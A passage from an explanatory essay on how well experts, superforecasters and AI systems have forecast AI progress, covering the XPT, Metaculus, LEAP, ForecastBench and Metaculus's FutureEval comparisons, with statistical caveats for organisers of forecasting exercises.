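which small disadvantages elsewhere could easily cancel out. The institute used a different, standardised score, but the same dilution occurs whenever a few questions on one subject enter a general average. An organiser who wants advice on AI should look at the AI questions separately.

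The experts may have led on those questions because they knew something about AI that the superforecasters did not, or simply because they expect rapid progress in the technology they work on. People who expect rapid progress will look better informed whenever AI advances quickly. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the tournament's AI experts did generally give somewhat earlier dates than other participants for AI reaching particular abilities. The climate results support the second explanation, since specialists in that field were also more optimistic than superforecasters, and were wrong.

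Four AI outcomes are too few to separate these explanations, especially because the outcomes are not independent. The same improvement in language models raised the scores on all the tests, so the four are closer to one surprise than to four. For the Olympiad question, participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold, and such a question can be settled early only if the event happens early. If AI had still been far from a gold medal in 2025, forecasters who expected slow progress would have had to wait to be proved right. The first date questions to be settled will therefore tend to favour people who expected fast progress.

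### Short-range accuracy and long-range risk

The institute also hoped to learn whether the more accurate forecasters held a particular view of the danger to humanity, but the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero. None was statistically significant.

A weak link could still exist. With 169 participants, a correlation has to be about 0.15 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A score based on 38 questions also contains a good deal of luck, which makes any real correlation look smaller. If half of the variation in scores were due to luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as

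0.2 × √0.5 = 0.14

and the tournament would probably have missed it. But these results give neither the people who are worried about AI nor the sceptics a reason to claim that better forecasters agree with them. For the same reason, an organiser cannot use short-range questions to decide which camp's estimates for 2100 deserve more weight.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the early survey of AI experts, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. Their Brier scores on the question will be 0.0001 and 0.008 if he has not, and 0.98 and 0.83 if he has. Both groups will look excellent in the first case and terrible in the second, so the outcome will be little help in judging which was better. A set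 of questions to which the groups give moderate but clearly different probabilities would be more informative.

### Metaculus's early AI questions

An earlier set of forecasts produced a similar pattern. In 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned a tournament on AI progress from the forecasting website Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. Metaculus's combined forecast had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications. It had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, although this could have been chance. Across all the questions, the errors cancelled out, so the forecasts looked unbiased.

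About 70 percent of the combined forecasts were better than a guess that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely. Even a perfect forecaster would sometimes lose to that guess, when an unlikely value came up. The forecasts were no more accurate on questions that attracted more people, within a range of about 25 to 100 forecasters. One would expect this if the additional forecasters mostly made the same errors as the others.

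Some of the questions were poor measures of AI progress. One group was about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than train AI. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after ChatGPT appeared, so they provide little evidence of how well Metaculus users have understood AI since then.

### LEAP's first results

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in 2025, so only its shortest-term forecasts can be checked. One was about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of hard programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of the hardest problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years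 earlier than the median expert expected.

The error is real but looks larger than it is. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading models before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three. With five successes out of 15, the 95 percent interval for a system's true success rate runs from about 12 to 62 percent. The question also depends on the highest score any system achieves, and the highest of many scores on a short test probably includes some luck.

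Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and has been a LEAP panellist since August 2025, compared a wider set of forecasts with events up to the autumn of 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports these results, among others:

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, as measured by the research organisation METR | Most expected 3 hours by the end of 2026 | AI reached 3 hours in April 2026 |
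| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd expected 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI assistance | Most expected 4 percent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 percent |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters expected 90 billion dollars by the end of 2026 | 100 billion by July 2026 |
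| Economic growth and employment | Most expected no large effect yet | No large effect so far |

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, so "3 hours" does not mean the AI worked for three hours.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Three of his own five LEAP forecasts fell inside his ranges, and the other two were much too low. His assessment is unofficial and uses questions he selected as a participant in the panel, and he has publicly argued since early 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. But the institute had also found that the median expert's benchmark forecasts underestimated progress, so the direction of those errors does not depend on Todd's choice of questions.

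The AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts may have made a larger error. In December 2024, their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Mathematicians have not formally validated the result, and doing so could take several years. If the result is correct, the median estimate was about 28 years too late. This question was also much closer to the researchers' work than the future of employment is.

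Todd also suggests that the errors arose because a low benchmark score tends to multiply, rather than rise by a fixed number of points, when systems improve steadily. Suppose a score has gone from 5 to 10 percent in six months. Adding five points every six months gives a forecast of 20 percent a year later, while doubling the score gives 40 percent. Doubling can't continue up to 100 percent, but it is the better guess while scores are low. An organiser who uses "extend the trend" as a baseline therefore has to state in advance what kind of trend to extend.

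### The 2025 biosecurity study

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) shows what such errors can mean for policy. It surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters about epidemics that people cause deliberately or by accident. The median expert put the annual chance of such an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

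Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test, OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, already appeared to match the virologists. The condition expected to raise the risk fivefold may have been met before the study came out.

This outcome checks the forecast of when AI would pass the test, but not the estimate of 1.5 percent, which the coming years won't settle quickly either. If the risk is 1.5 percent a year, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 86 percent (0.985¹⁰). If the risk is still 0.3 percent, the chance is 97 percent (0.997¹⁰). Ten years without one would therefore favor the lower figure only slightly.

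The study's experts also gave the higher estimate when they thought the condition was years away. Now that AI seems to meet it, they might say that 1.5 percent is right, or that the laboratory test was a poor sign of danger. Asking the same people again would show which view they hold. An organiser who intends to base a policy on a conditional forecast can plan this follow-up from the start.

### From benchmarks to wider effects

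In Todd's comparison, revenue and the use of AI at work, like benchmark scores, grew faster than most forecasters expected, but the effect on economic growth and employment has so far been as small as most of them predicted. An analyst who had raised every forecast to correct for the benchmark errors would have overestimated the economic effects.

The effect on arrival dates depends on why a person expected AI to take so long. Suppose Nora said in 2022 that human-level AI would arrive in 2062, allowing 20 years for AI to master difficult tests and another 20 for it to become reliable and cheap enough to do whole jobs. If AI masters the tests in five years, her date moves to 2047, because her error on the first stage does not show that she was wrong about the second. But if AI improved quickly because companies spent far more than she had expected, that money may shorten the second stage too,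 and her date should be earlier still.

Nora can make this adjustment because she divided her forecast into parts. Someone who only said "2062" could move the date by any number of years and claim to have accounted for the news. Organisers who collect reasons and intermediate forecasts along with dates can later check whether people revised their dates consistently.

LEAP's panellists have changed their general expectations only a little. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, they rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. Given how far benchmark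 scores had exceeded forecasts in the meantime, the panellists apparently thought that test results were weak evidence of AI's eventual importance, or had already expected a large impact for other reasons.

### Language models as forecasters

Improvements in AI have also made language models a new kind of respondent. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares their forecasts with people's. Every two weeks, it releases questions about future events, so the models can't have seen the answers in their training data. *Dataset questions* come from regularly updated statistics, such as share prices or the number of protests in a country. *Market questions* come from forecasting websites and prediction markets, and more often concern one-off events.

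*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that when the benchmark started, the best models were roughly as accurate as the public's median forecast and significantly less accurate than the superforecasters' median. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that about a year later the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better), while the public's median had fallen from second place to 22nd. Before the latest results, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026.

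They seem to have done so sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, combines several language models with searches for recent information. AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions.

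"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally good". A test can fail to find a difference because there is none or because the data are too noisy. If the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time. The result is compatible with equal accuracy or a modest lead for the superforecasters.

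Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the superforecasters answered only once, in mid-2024, and that the AI systems have since answered entirely different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty but acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The superforecasters also worked under time pressure and without teams, although earlier research found that they do best in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. Its objections to the design are still sound, even though AI systems have since erased the superforecasters' lead on market questions that Good Judgment reported in April 2026.

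Another complication is that participants see the market's price for each market question. In a re-analysis titled *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous forum user Dominus (2026) calculates what a system would score by repeating that price. On the benchmark's scale, 100 is perfect and always answering 50 percent scores 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models without the price | 51.5 |
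| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market price available to them. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Much of what looks like forecasting skill on these questions therefore comes from the traders who set the price. Models would not have that help on a subject like AI in 2050, which has no active market. The superforecasters also saw the prices, so the table does not show how well they would forecast without them.

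LEAP had asked when AI would beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The July results do not settle the question, because the systems have matched the superforecasters without clearly beating them. But unless progress stops, this will be another forecast that underestimated the pace of AI progress, and on this question the superforecasters will have been closer than the experts. Some superforecasters expected an early date because many systems enter every two weeks, and they argued that one would eventually get a good enough score by chance.

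### People and models on the same questions

Metaculus has run a more direct comparison. Between January and April 2026, ten of its professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answered 99 questions that AI systems were answering at the same time. Metaculus used other questions to select the ten best of 173 AI entrants, then compared the two teams' combined forecasts. For each yes-or-no question, it calculated

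Score = 100 × ln(AI team's probability / professionals' probability)

using the probability that each team gave to what actually happened. A negative score means that the professionals did better.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives an average score of −1.25, with a 95 percent interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025 the average was −20. If the professionals gave 60 percent to something that happened, a score of −20 would correspond to 49 percent from the AI team, and a score of −1.25 to just over 59 percent. The professionals' remaining lead could be due to chance. But nine of the ten professionals would have ranked individually above every AI system.

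The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the AI systems had an hour and a half. Some organisers may care more about which forecast is best at a given cost. According to the Hindustan Times, a prediction from superforecasters can cost more than 10,000 dollars and take a week, whereas one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition with hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, calls such results closer to exhibitions than to strict tests. The human entrants may not have been the best in the world, and when many AI systems compete, a few are likely to do well by luck. The result is more convincing alongside the ForecastBench and Metaculus comparisons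 than alone.

In all three comparisons, most questions were settled within months. ForecastBench includes forecasts up to ten years ahead, but most of those cannot be scored yet. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage over AI when forecasting years ahead. Nobody has been able to test this, because competent AI forecasters have not existed for long enough.

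Models may also be weaker at the conditional questions that matter most for policy, such as how much a licensing law would change the losses from cyberattacks. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Specialists the blog consulted expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test of conditional forecasts. It also planned to question superforecasters again in autumn 2026, which would replace the two-year-old answers its comparison still uses.
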